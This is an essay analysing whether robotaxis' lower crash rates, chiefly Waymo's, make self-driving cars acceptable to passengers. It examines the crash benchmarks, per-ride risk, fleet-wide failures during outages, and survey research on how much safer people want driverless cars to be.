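# Is a lower average accident rate enough to make self-driving cars acceptable to passengers?

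## The argument and what "acceptable" means

Self-driving taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. But in a Pew Research Center survey, 71% of American adults said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a self-driving car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

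The assumption that a low accident rate makes a car acceptable to the person inside it needs testing. Two explanations of passengers' unease about self-driving cars rely on it. One is that people haven't heard about the crash record yet and will get in once they do. The other is that their unease is simply a mistake.

### The car and the person in it

A self-driving car drives itself within set conditions, with nobody responsible for watching the road. The conditions might be a particular part of a city, or certain kinds of road and weather. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying passengers.

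The words about watching the road matter most in that definition, because many cars on sale can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for long stretches but still need a driver. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, makes this distinction. At Level 2, the system controls both steering and speed, and NHTSA summarises the human's role as "you drive, you monitor". At Level 3, the system drives, but someone must be ready to take over when prompted, so that person is a standby driver, not a passenger. At Level 4, the summary is "system drives, you ride", within limited service areas. Robotaxis are Level 4, so we can learn little about their safety from the record of a Level 2 car, which a human and a machine produced together.

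A robotaxi passenger can do quite a lot during the ride, but none of the driving. According to Waymo's help page for riders, *In-car features*, the passenger can tap a button to start the trip, work the windows, choose the music, set the temperature from 59 to 83 degrees Fahrenheit and call a support agent at any time. Riders can also change the destination or add a stop, according to a company statement in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. Pressing the "Pull over" button ends the ride early, though the car chooses where to stop.

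Waymo's Jaguars still have a steering wheel and pedals, but the rules forbid passengers to touch them. If someone does, according to InsideEVs' *‘Resisting The Urge’*, the car should stop safely and alert the support team, who may send an employee to drive the rest of the trip. After a collision or an unexpected stop, Waymo asks passengers to stay in the car with their seat belts on, leave the controls alone and wait for support to contact them, unless they urgently need to get out. A passenger in an ordinary taxi can't steer either but can ask the driver to slow down, and Waymo's help page lists no button for that.

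### The argument from the average

An average accident rate is the number of crashes of some stated severity divided by the miles driven, over a whole fleet or a whole population of drivers. The human benchmark is that same figure for human drivers on comparable roads. With those two notions in hand, the argument from the average goes like this:

1. Self-driving cars crash less per mile than human drivers on comparable roads.
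2. So this passenger runs less risk in a self-driving car than in the alternative.
3. Risk of harm is what should decide between two otherwise similar rides.
4. People respond to evidence about risk.

So a lower average accident rate is enough to make self-driving cars acceptable to their passengers.

A sensible person might readily grant each step, but the steps are different kinds of claim. Step 1 is a matter of counting. Step 2 moves from a fleet to one person on one trip, and compares that trip with whatever the person would otherwise have done, such as riding with a tired stranger or driving their own car sober at noon. Step 3 is a claim about reasons, and it depends heavily on what "otherwise similar" means. For example, two rides may not be similar if only one has a driver to talk to. Step 4 is a psychological claim that researchers can test.

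The conclusion is also ambiguous. It could be a prediction that a better safety record will lead people to ride, or a normative claim that the record gives them good enough reason to ride, so that people who know it and still refuse are making a mistake. The prediction depends on step 4, and it requires people to hear about the record, believe it and base their decision on risk, whether or not they should. The normative claim doesn't need step 4, because people might be wrong to ignore the evidence even if everyone did.

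Evidence for one reading is therefore often not evidence for the other. The number of people who ride in robotaxis would not show whether the riders, or the people who stay out, have judged well. High ridership would confirm the prediction only if safety was what attracted the passengers. They may have chosen robotaxis because the fare was low, or because they like riding without a stranger in the front seat.

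In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) use both readings of "acceptable". They first ask whether governments should keep self-driving cars off the roads until they are 90% safer than human drivers, or allow them as soon as they are safer than the average driver. They cite an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that allowing them earlier would save hundreds of thousands more lives over thirty years. They then predict that many consumers will refuse a car that is only slightly safer than average. They attribute much of that refusal to psychological biases, so they are judging it as well as predicting it. Surveys can measure how safe people require the cars to be, but calling that requirement a mistake takes a further argument. The RAND estimate isn't enough on its own, because it counts lives across a whole country, and a passenger could accept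 every figure in it and still ask what this particular ride offers them.

People can also believe self-driving cars will be safe and still feel uncomfortable with them. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with them too, but that Londoners also tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. This is probably less of a problem for step 4 than it seems, because the belief is about the future, and about equal rather than greater safety. Someone could reasonably hold it and still feel uncomfortable until the cars become that safe.

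### Four senses of "acceptable"

The word "acceptable" causes as much trouble as "should". It can mean at least four things.

Being willing to take one ride is a low standard of acceptability. A tourist in Phoenix, for example, might order a robotaxi out of curiosity, without considering crash statistics.

Or the person may be at ease during the ride, answering email and forgetting about the empty front seat. But Bishop reports that even among Americans who have tried a driverless car, only four in ten expect to feel very or extremely comfortable during a ride.

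"Acceptable" can also mean that passengers regularly choose the car over the alternatives, as when a commuter with two taxi apps opens the robotaxi one first most mornings. That choice depends partly on fares, waiting times and the quality of the other options. Someone who finds a robotaxi acceptable compared with a night bus may still prefer a ride from a friend.

Finally, someone may be content to have self-driving cars on the road, whether or not they ever mean to ride in one. A cyclist who is happy to share a street with robotaxis accepts them in this sense. This acceptance can be conditional. Wilson (2026), in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*, describes a Liaison Strategies poll in which Torontonians would let Waymo test its vehicles in the city, but only with a human driver behind the wheel. A car with a human watching the road is not strictly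 a self-driving car, so the respondents accepted Waymo and its equipment on their streets but not driverless cars.

A person can accept self-driving cars in one sense and not in another. A nurse in Phoenix, for example, might regularly take a robotaxi home from her late shift because it comes quickly and she would rather not be alone with a driver she doesn't know. Yet she never relaxes in it, and at a public meeting she might well oppose allowing more of them on the street where her children cycle. Her neighbour thinks robotaxis have greatly improved the local crossings, but he refuses to ride in one. Whether either of them accepts self-driving cars depends on whether "accept" means riding in them, feeling at ease in them or supporting their use on local streets.

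The argument from the average doesn't apply equally well to all four senses of "acceptable". It applies best to choosing a ride, whether once or every day, because people can have reasons for their choices. It applies poorly to feeling at ease, since it makes much less sense to tell a passenger that she ought to enjoy the safer car than that she ought to take it. As for the cars' presence on the road, the risk that matters falls largely on people outside the car, who did not choose it, so a figure for the passenger's own risk would not settle whether that presence is acceptable. The Pew question was about comfort, so some of the 71% might still take a ride if no other taxi were available.

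### Where the expectation came from

The idea that safety would win people over predates the robotaxi business, and in the 2010s it relied heavily on one statistic. The U.S. Department of Transportation's press release *U.S. DOT Issues Federal Policy for Safe Testing and Deployment* (2016) quotes Mark Rosekind, then the head of the regulator NHTSA, as saying that 94% of crashes on American roads are "caused by a human choice or error" and that automation held enormous promise to address the overwhelming majority of them. Two years later, NHTSA's website, archived as *Automated Vehicles for Safety*, called the figure a "critical and tragic fact" about serious crashes and held out the prospect of removing human error "from the crash equation". It is easy to infer from the statistic that replacing human drivers would eliminate 94% of crashes.

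The 94% figure comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page memo by the statistician Santokh Singh. Between 2005 and 2007, investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, a sample representing about 2.2 million nationwide. They normally gave each crash a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact and often the last in a chain of failures. They assigned that reason to the driver in 94% of cases, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and left the rest as unknown. Singh wrote that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", nor as a finding of fault.

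Suppose a driver comes over a rise a little fast, towards a badly lit crossing, and brakes too late. The crash is counted among the 94% because the last failure was the driver's, but the rise and the poor lighting are still there for the next driver, human or otherwise. A computer that replaces the driver can also misjudge a gap. Shariff and colleagues add that the inference from the 94% figure depends on automation bringing no new kinds of fatal crash.

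Depending on such assumptions about the self-driving car, the same national survey of crashes can suggest that a third, 72% or 94% of them were avoidable. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) sorted the driver errors in more than 5,000 of those crashes by type. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (IIHS, 2020) reports that 23% of the crashes came purely from failures to see or notice something, and another 10% involved a driver who was drunk, asleep, ill or otherwise incapacitated. A car that has good sensors and never tires might prevent those crashes, about a third of the total, but the rest might still happen unless engineers programmed the cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. An industry consortium, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, objected that a self-driving car would not speed or break traffic laws. If those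 crashes are counted too, it said in a statement carried by Fudzilla, 72% were avoidable.

In January 2022, Jennifer Homendy, then chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates accidents, called NHTSA's continued use of the figure "dangerous." Her main complaint, reported in TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, was that the figure relieved everyone except drivers of responsibility for safer roads. NHTSA removed it from its materials within days, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022).

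Waymo's cars have since reduced crashes by much more than the one-third that IIHS thought better perception and sober driving might prevent. The comparison is rough, since IIHS imagined a country in which every vehicle drove itself, and Waymo's cars share a handful of cities with human drivers. Still, it suggests that the IIHS researchers were right that a car must drive more cautiously than people do, as well as see better, to avoid more than a third of crashes. Waymo's record doesn't support the 94% figure, but anyone defending step 1 can leave that figure out, because the support for the step now comes from counting crashes and miles.

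## What an average accident rate tells one passenger

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, mostly in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company calls these "rider-only" miles, though the cars often carried no passengers. Waymo publishes the number of crashes over that distance by severity, alongside an estimate of how many human drivers would have had in the same areas.

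| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo (or the human driver's own car) | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The differences are too large to be due to chance. Step 1 of the argument from the average, that these cars crash less per mile, therefore depends mainly on whether the figures in the human column are right. Those figures take much more work to produce than Waymo's.

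### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's researchers start from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the places where the cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more frequent in the dense parts of a city. They count crashes regardless of fault, so a crash in which someone rear-ends a robotaxi at a red light counts against Waymo, as it would against a human driver.

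They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people drive 100 miles each and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A robotaxi that collides with another car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it would seem twice as dangerous if compared with the figure of one crash in 200 miles.

Robotaxi companies must report every crash with an alleged injury to NHTSA, but human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to correct for this. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82%, so Waymo's lower rate doesn't depend on the correction. The other rows have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than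 they are.

### An outside estimate

Waymo designed that comparison and has an obvious interest in the result. In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead read the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed with NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents on private property and events that weren't crashes, which left 736. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

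Driverless Waymos had 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The method involves judgement, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and counting every "maybe" as a "yes" worked against Waymo. The estimate is only partly independent, because Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions.

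Differences in crash severity probably explain most of the gap between 68% and Waymo's own 82%. The IIHS count includes crashes that only dented doors or bumpers. Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer crashes that injured someone.

The two sources disagree more seriously about San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's crash rate only 35% below the human rate. Their benchmark covers the whole urban area, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars operate. This difference hardly matters in Phoenix, where both benchmarks are 1.33 injury crashes per million miles without the correction for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is about 4.6 and the IIHS benchmark used by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo's weighting seems to give a better estimate of how often human drivers would crash on the same streets, but the size of Waymo's estimated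 safety advantage depends heavily on it. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's current injury crash rate in the city is about half the human rate.

Differences in speed are harder to account for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit for either group, so the effect can't be measured. But crashes on fast roads cause worse injuries, so Waymo's use of slower streets could account for some of the 95% reduction in serious injuries.

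Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) makes a different objection, that city streets have not become safer since the robotaxis arrived. San Francisco recorded 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, while deaths went from 26 to 27. That is a fair reply to anyone who credits Waymo with transforming a city, but it is weak evidence about Waymo's crash rate, because human drivers in the IIHS study covered more than 4,000 miles for every mile a Waymo drove. Waymo's share has grown since then, but a small fleet could almost never crash and still not change a city's totals much.

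### The gain on one ride

A reduction of 95% sounds decisive, but a passenger deciding about tonight's trip also needs to know what it is 95% of. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, a fall of 94.8%. That implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 observed. For a ride of five miles:

- with an average human driver, 58 × 5 / 271.3 million, or about 1 in 940,000;
- in a Waymo, 3 × 5 / 271.3 million, or about 1 in 18 million.

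The difference is almost exactly one in a million. The previous update, Waymo's *From the road* (2026), covered about 220 million miles through the end of March. It showed much the same difference, with the robotaxi's risk at about 1 in 15 million.

A rate based on only three crashes is very uncertain. By the standard statistical method, the fleet's true average over that distance could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the real reduction might be as low as 85% or as high as 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo waits for the police report before it classes an injury as serious. The gain per ride would change little, though. Even with nine crashes it would be about 0.9 in a million, because almost all of it comes from avoiding the risk of a human driver.

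The figure counts crashes in which anyone was seriously hurt, including pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. The passenger's own gain must therefore be smaller than one in a million, but the data don't show by how much. The nearest measure of the passenger's own risk is the airbag row for the car itself. The chance of an airbag deploying in the car during a five-mile ride is about 1 in 190,000 with a human driver and 1 in 4 million in a Waymo. That is a gain of roughly five in a million, though many of those crashes would leave the passenger shaken but unhurt.

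Counting airbag deployments also helps with the problem of empty cars. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Empty cars lower the injury rate per mile without making any passenger safer, because they have no occupants to injure. Their airbags still deploy in a hard collision, so empty cars can't explain the reduction in airbag crashes.

The reduction in risk also varies by city, mainly because human drivers' crash rates do. Waymo's figures imply a reduction of nearly two in a million per ride in San Francisco, but less than half of one in a million in Phoenix, where the human benchmark for serious crashes is only a quarter as high.

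The safety gain on a single ride is real but tiny, though it adds up for a regular passenger. Someone who took 500 such rides a year for ten years would have about a 1 in 190 chance of being in a serious-injury crash if driven by average humans, and about a 1 in 3,600 chance in Waymos. Passengers can't decide from these figures alone whether the lower risk is worth putting up with a ride they dislike.

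### Why deaths are harder to compare

Passengers probably worry most about dying, and the evidence is thinnest on deaths. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to demonstrate that it was no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, a rate F of 0.0000000109 per mile. A fleet as deadly as human drivers has a 1 − F chance of driving one mile without a death. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Fn).

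To be 95% confident that a fleet is safer than human drivers, we need to see it drive enough miles without a death that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would do the same only 5% of the time. If F is the human death rate per mile and n is the number of miles, that probability is e^(−Fn). Setting it equal to 0.05 gives Fn ≈ 3, so n is about 3/F, or 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to estimate its death rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths.

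Waymo has nearly reached 275 million miles, but the formula assumes no deaths, and at least two people have died in crashes involving its cars. NBC Bay Area described a January 2025 crash in San Francisco as the first fatal one involving a driverless car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist died in Tempe, near Phoenix. According to the crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, he hit the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian. He fell into the next lane, where another car struck him. A third death occurred in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo's figures don't include this death because they cover an earlier period and leave out Dallas.

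The human benchmark includes many drivers who were not at fault, so the Tempe crash should count too, even though it would be odd to blame Waymo for it. With two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3, and the required distance rises to nearly 580 million miles.

The national death rate, however, is a poor match for Waymo's driving because it includes freeways and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in their study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over the distance Waymo has driven. If the two known crashes are the only ones, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. That is encouraging but narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths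 because it says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

Waymo points to simulations in which its engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But simulations of past human crashes can't reveal a new kind of fatal mistake, and neither can a low rate of serious injuries if the mistake is rare enough.

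### Who the average driver is

Everything so far compares Waymo with an average. In a hypothetical town, 100 drivers all drive the same distance. Ninety of them crash twice per million miles. The other ten drink, text or race, and crash 22 times per million miles. The town's average is (90 × 2 + 10 × 22) / 100, or 4 crashes per million miles, which is close to the human rate in the IIHS study. Yet 90 of the 100 drivers crash half as often as the average.

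Suppose a robotaxi company arrives with cars that crash three times per million miles. That is 25% below the town's average, so step 1 is true of them. But any of the ninety who gave up driving for a robotaxi would raise their risk by 50%, so step 2, that this passenger runs less risk in the self-driving car, doesn't follow from step 1. The ninety would be right to say they are safer than average, whether or not most people tend to rate themselves above the typical person (the better-than-average effect).

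Step 2 still holds for Waymo because its margin is so large. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, it would be safer even than the ninety, though by 36% rather than 68%. The town is invented, and nobody has measured the real spread of risk among drivers in these cities, but Kalra and Paddock cite figures that help to bound it. Alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Subtracting all three shares cuts the human rate by a little over half, and even that is too much, because the shares overlap and a drunk driver's crash might have happened anyway. If serious-injury crashes follow a similar pattern, Waymo's rate would still be nearly 90% below that of sober, alert and rested drivers. Waymo's margin is smaller for minor crashes, so a careful driver should be less confident of the gain there.

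Nobody can yet directly compare self-driving cars with sober, attentive drivers, because there is no count of the miles those drivers travel. Teoh and colleagues state that their benchmark reflects average human driving, including that of impaired and aggressive drivers, and that beating it doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

Drivers of newer cars are one group for which better data exist. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's percentage advantage over drivers of recent models was nearly as large as its advantage over human drivers overall: 90% fewer bodily injury claims, compared with 92%.

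Many passengers would not otherwise have driven themselves. If the alternative is a taxi or an Uber, the relevant figure is the crash rate of professional drivers, and Waymo says that no public data exist for calculating it across the range of crash severities. Professional drivers may be safer than average because they have more practice, or less safe because they get tired on long shifts. If the alternative is a bus, the benchmark does not apply, since it covers only passenger vehicles, and moving from a heavy bus to any car may well be less safe. The figure of one in a million best fits people who would otherwise have ridden with a randomly chosen motorist, and hardly anyone travels that way.

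### Other companies, roads and kinds of crash

Nearly all the evidence that self-driving cars have a lower average accident rate comes from Waymo, so a passenger riding with another company in Wuhan or Las Vegas can't rely on it. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operations in 2023, had 38 police-reportable crashes without a driver that year, compared with Waymo's 16, but without Cruise's mileage nobody can compare their crash rates. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* adds that Tesla redacts nearly everything important from its crash reports. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, has announced over 118 million driverless miles,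 but the Chinese government releases no crash data.

Even for a Waymo passenger, the average accident rate applies only to certain trips. The published comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five cities it covers gets much snow. It also combines every version of the software since the service began, so a passenger who relies on it just after an update is assuming that the new version is at least as safe as the old ones.

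The overall 82% reduction in injury crashes combines very different results. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 404. In front-to-rear collisions, it had 88 against a predicted 169, a fall of only 48%. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes, reported between August 2025 and March 2026, that were serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, which helps to explain the difference. Better software can prevent only some of the crashes caused by other drivers following too closely.

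When Waymo's cars did contribute to a crash, they had mostly stopped in a bad place or stayed there too long. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not yet cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. A little over two minutes later, an SUV steering around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

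That crash would not appear in Waymo's comparison even if it had happened on a surface street, because nothing touched the Waymo. Excluding such crashes keeps the count fair, since police records also omit vehicles that nobody hit. But the crash rate then misses some of the harm a badly placed car can do, and it misses more when many cars stop at once.

### When many cars fail together

In a correlated failure, a single fault or event affects many cars at the same time. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis stalls on average once in 1,000 days. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls each day, and a support team can easily deal with it. If they all have the same cause, no car stalls for years and then all 1,000 stall on one afternoon. The average rate and one passenger's chance of stalling on a random day are the same in both cases, but a stalled passenger waits longer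 for help when the whole fleet stalls at once.

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The company had adopted these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. That day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up and cars waited in the road.

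The fullest public account is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area, and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a city hearing in March 2026, someone had to retrieve a car at least 63 times.

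One stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency line and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed the failure on how Waymo managed its operations rather than on the cars' software (Fortune, 2025).

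*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that BART trains and Muni light rail also cut back service that night. But human drivers at a dark junction each decide for themselves what to do. Some decide badly, but they don't all have to wait for the same office to answer.

Waymo has since changed the procedure. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the company can now send instructions to the whole fleet during an outage, so cars don't have to send a query about each dark traffic light. This should prevent a repeat. Shared software has the advantage that one lesson reaches every car at once, though a mistaken instruction could spread just as quickly.

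The cause can also lie inside the system. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze on the roads of Wuhan, in what the police called a "system failure". Gioino (2026) writes that the failure trapped passengers for up to two hours, some on overpasses and elevated roads. The police reported no injuries and said passengers could get out safely, but a traffic officer quoted by GDN Online said some had hesitated to step into heavy traffic. Understanding AI reports that the failure seems to have caused several crashes.

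A stalled car that nobody hits adds nothing to the average accident rate, even if it delays an ambulance. Correlated failures, in which one fault affects many cars at once, also make the crash statistics less reliable. The confidence intervals around Waymo's figures are calculated as if each crash were independent, which is reasonable when a driver runs into the back of a robotaxi at a red light but not when a faulty update causes many crashes. If an update caused 55 serious-injury crashes in a single day, it would cancel Waymo's entire reduction in such crashes over 271 million miles. Nothing suggests that such a day is likely, but a record without one can't show how rare it is, and the harm would grow with the number of cars on the road.

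## How much safer people say the car must be

Acceptable risk is the level of risk that people say they would tolerate in return for a benefit, or that they tolerate in practice. It is rarely zero. A national speed limit of 20 mph would save many lives, but most drivers would think the extra safety wasn't worth the longer journeys.

If passengers would tolerate only a fifth of the human crash rate, they might refuse a car that was 30% safer than a human driver even while responding to evidence about risk, as step 4 of the argument from the average requires.

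### Watching people and asking them

Researchers can infer acceptable risk from what people do (revealed preference) or ask people about it (stated preference). Otway and Cohen (1975) drew this distinction in *Revealed Preferences* while commenting on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had used the first method.

Starr argued in *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969) that society uses trial, error and correction to reach an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its accidental deaths. If so, the death rate of a long-established activity shows how much risk people will accept for its benefits. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, people tolerate roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from things they can hardly avoid, such as the electricity supply.

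By this reasoning, a robotaxi passenger should be fairly easy to satisfy because, unlike a cyclist beside the car, she chose to get in. Starr's method also treats a new technology as acceptable if it is no more dangerous than existing ones with similar benefits, so a robotaxi as safe as an ordinary taxi would pass. The method's weakness is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or have no alternative. For example, a man in a town without buses has to drive to work even if he thinks the death rate is too high.

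In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Participants said whether each one was too risky, acceptable as it was, or safer than it needed to be. If they didn't find it acceptable as it was, they said how many times safer it should be or how many times riskier it could be. The instructions defined a risk as acceptable if making the activity or technology safer would not be worth the cost. About half the answers were "too risky".

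Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the exercise online with 75 Americans. Only 26% of their answers were "too risky", but participants who rated the risks of each item first wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer, and those who rated the benefits first wanted them to be 4.7 times safer. Participants wanted a larger improvement only for skiing and police work. They rated handguns the riskiest item on the list, yet considered that risk about acceptable. With so few participants these figures are rough, but they show that people who want self-driving cars to be safer may well want ordinary cars to be safer too.

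### Dread and unfamiliarity

The 1978 participants also rated each risk on nine scales, such as how new it was, how far skill could control it and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers. The ratings largely reduced to two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread combined gut-level fear with the prospect of many deaths at once. Unfamiliarity was high for risks that were new, poorly understood or slow to cause harm.

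Slovic later argued that these dimensions, especially dread, predict ordinary people's perception of risk better than annual deaths do. Nuclear power is the standard example, since it kills far fewer people than cars do but frightens people far more. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, the two dimensions accounted for about 60% of the variation in perceived risk across the 30 items. Dread raised perceived risk, as Slovic would expect, but unfamiliarity lowered it, so the evidence for that half of the theory is weaker.

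| Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants | Motor vehicles | Commercial aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread (1 to 7) | 2.56 | 4.49 | 5.28 |
| Control through skill or care (1 to 7) | 4.41 | 2.68 | 2.19 |
| Perceived risk (least risky item = 10) | 50 | 34 | 64 |
| Times safer it should be (risks first / benefits first) | 7.9 / 4.7 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 2.5 / 2.7 |

The participants dreaded flying much more than driving, but they thought driving was far too dangerous and flying was a little safer than it needed to be (a figure below 1 means that the risk could acceptably rise). Dread therefore differs from the demand for more safety, and a good safety record can meet that demand without removing the dread.

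Self-driving cars weren't on the list. Like air passengers, the people riding in them can't prevent a crash through their own skill or care, and the technology is much newer than the airliner. Naiseh, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, cite a Japanese study in which both dread and unfamiliarity shaped how risky people thought the cars were. Park, Kim and Moon (2025), in *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, used Slovic's approach in a 2019 survey of 2,000 South Koreans and found that knowledge, mental image and perceived risk all influenced acceptance. But their questions about risk concerned AI and robot technology in general, so the results don't show where the car itself would fall on the two dimensions.

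### Where "four to five times as safe" comes from

Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China, and concluded that a self-driving car must be four to five times as safe as a human-driven one. That means cutting deaths by 75% to 80%, according to *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2018). In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent then asked 549 people in South Korea similar questions and ran three further studies. Their figures for China come from the Tianjin survey, so the two papers cover only two national samples.

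Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, and randomly gave each person a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving cars. It listed eight possible death rates, from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million, with similar lists for injuries and property damage. People marked each rate "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". Liu and colleagues counted the last two answers as acceptance.

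They then plotted the share of people who accepted each death rate against the rate itself, on a logarithmic scale. The points fell close to a straight line, with acceptance dropping as the risk rose. If A is the share who accept and f is the number of deaths per person per year, the lines for South Korea were:

- for human-driven cars, A = −0.121 ln f − 0.891;
- for self-driving cars, A = −0.096 ln f − 0.752.

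Setting A to 0.5 and solving for f gives the risk that half the respondents accept. For human-driven cars, ln f is about −11.5, which corresponds to one death a year per 100,000 people. For self-driving cars, ln f is about −13, or one death a year per 450,000 people. A self-driving car would therefore have to be about 4.6 times as safe as a human-driven one to satisfy as many people.

The ratio changes with the share of people the car has to satisfy:

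| Share of South Koreans who accept | Yearly risk of death, human-driven | Yearly risk of death, self-driving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 56,000 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 450,000 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 10 million | 8.7 |

Liu and colleagues averaged the ratios at six levels of acceptance between 30% and 80%, which gave 5.5 for South Korea and 4.7 for China. "Four to five times" is a loose summary of those averages. Some of the Chinese ratios also rely on extrapolation, because the line for self-driving cars reaches 80% acceptance at a risk of about 1 in 130 million, far below the lowest rate on the questionnaire. People asked for a smaller improvement for less serious crashes. The average ratio for injuries was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and the ratio for property damage was 3.5 in both countries.

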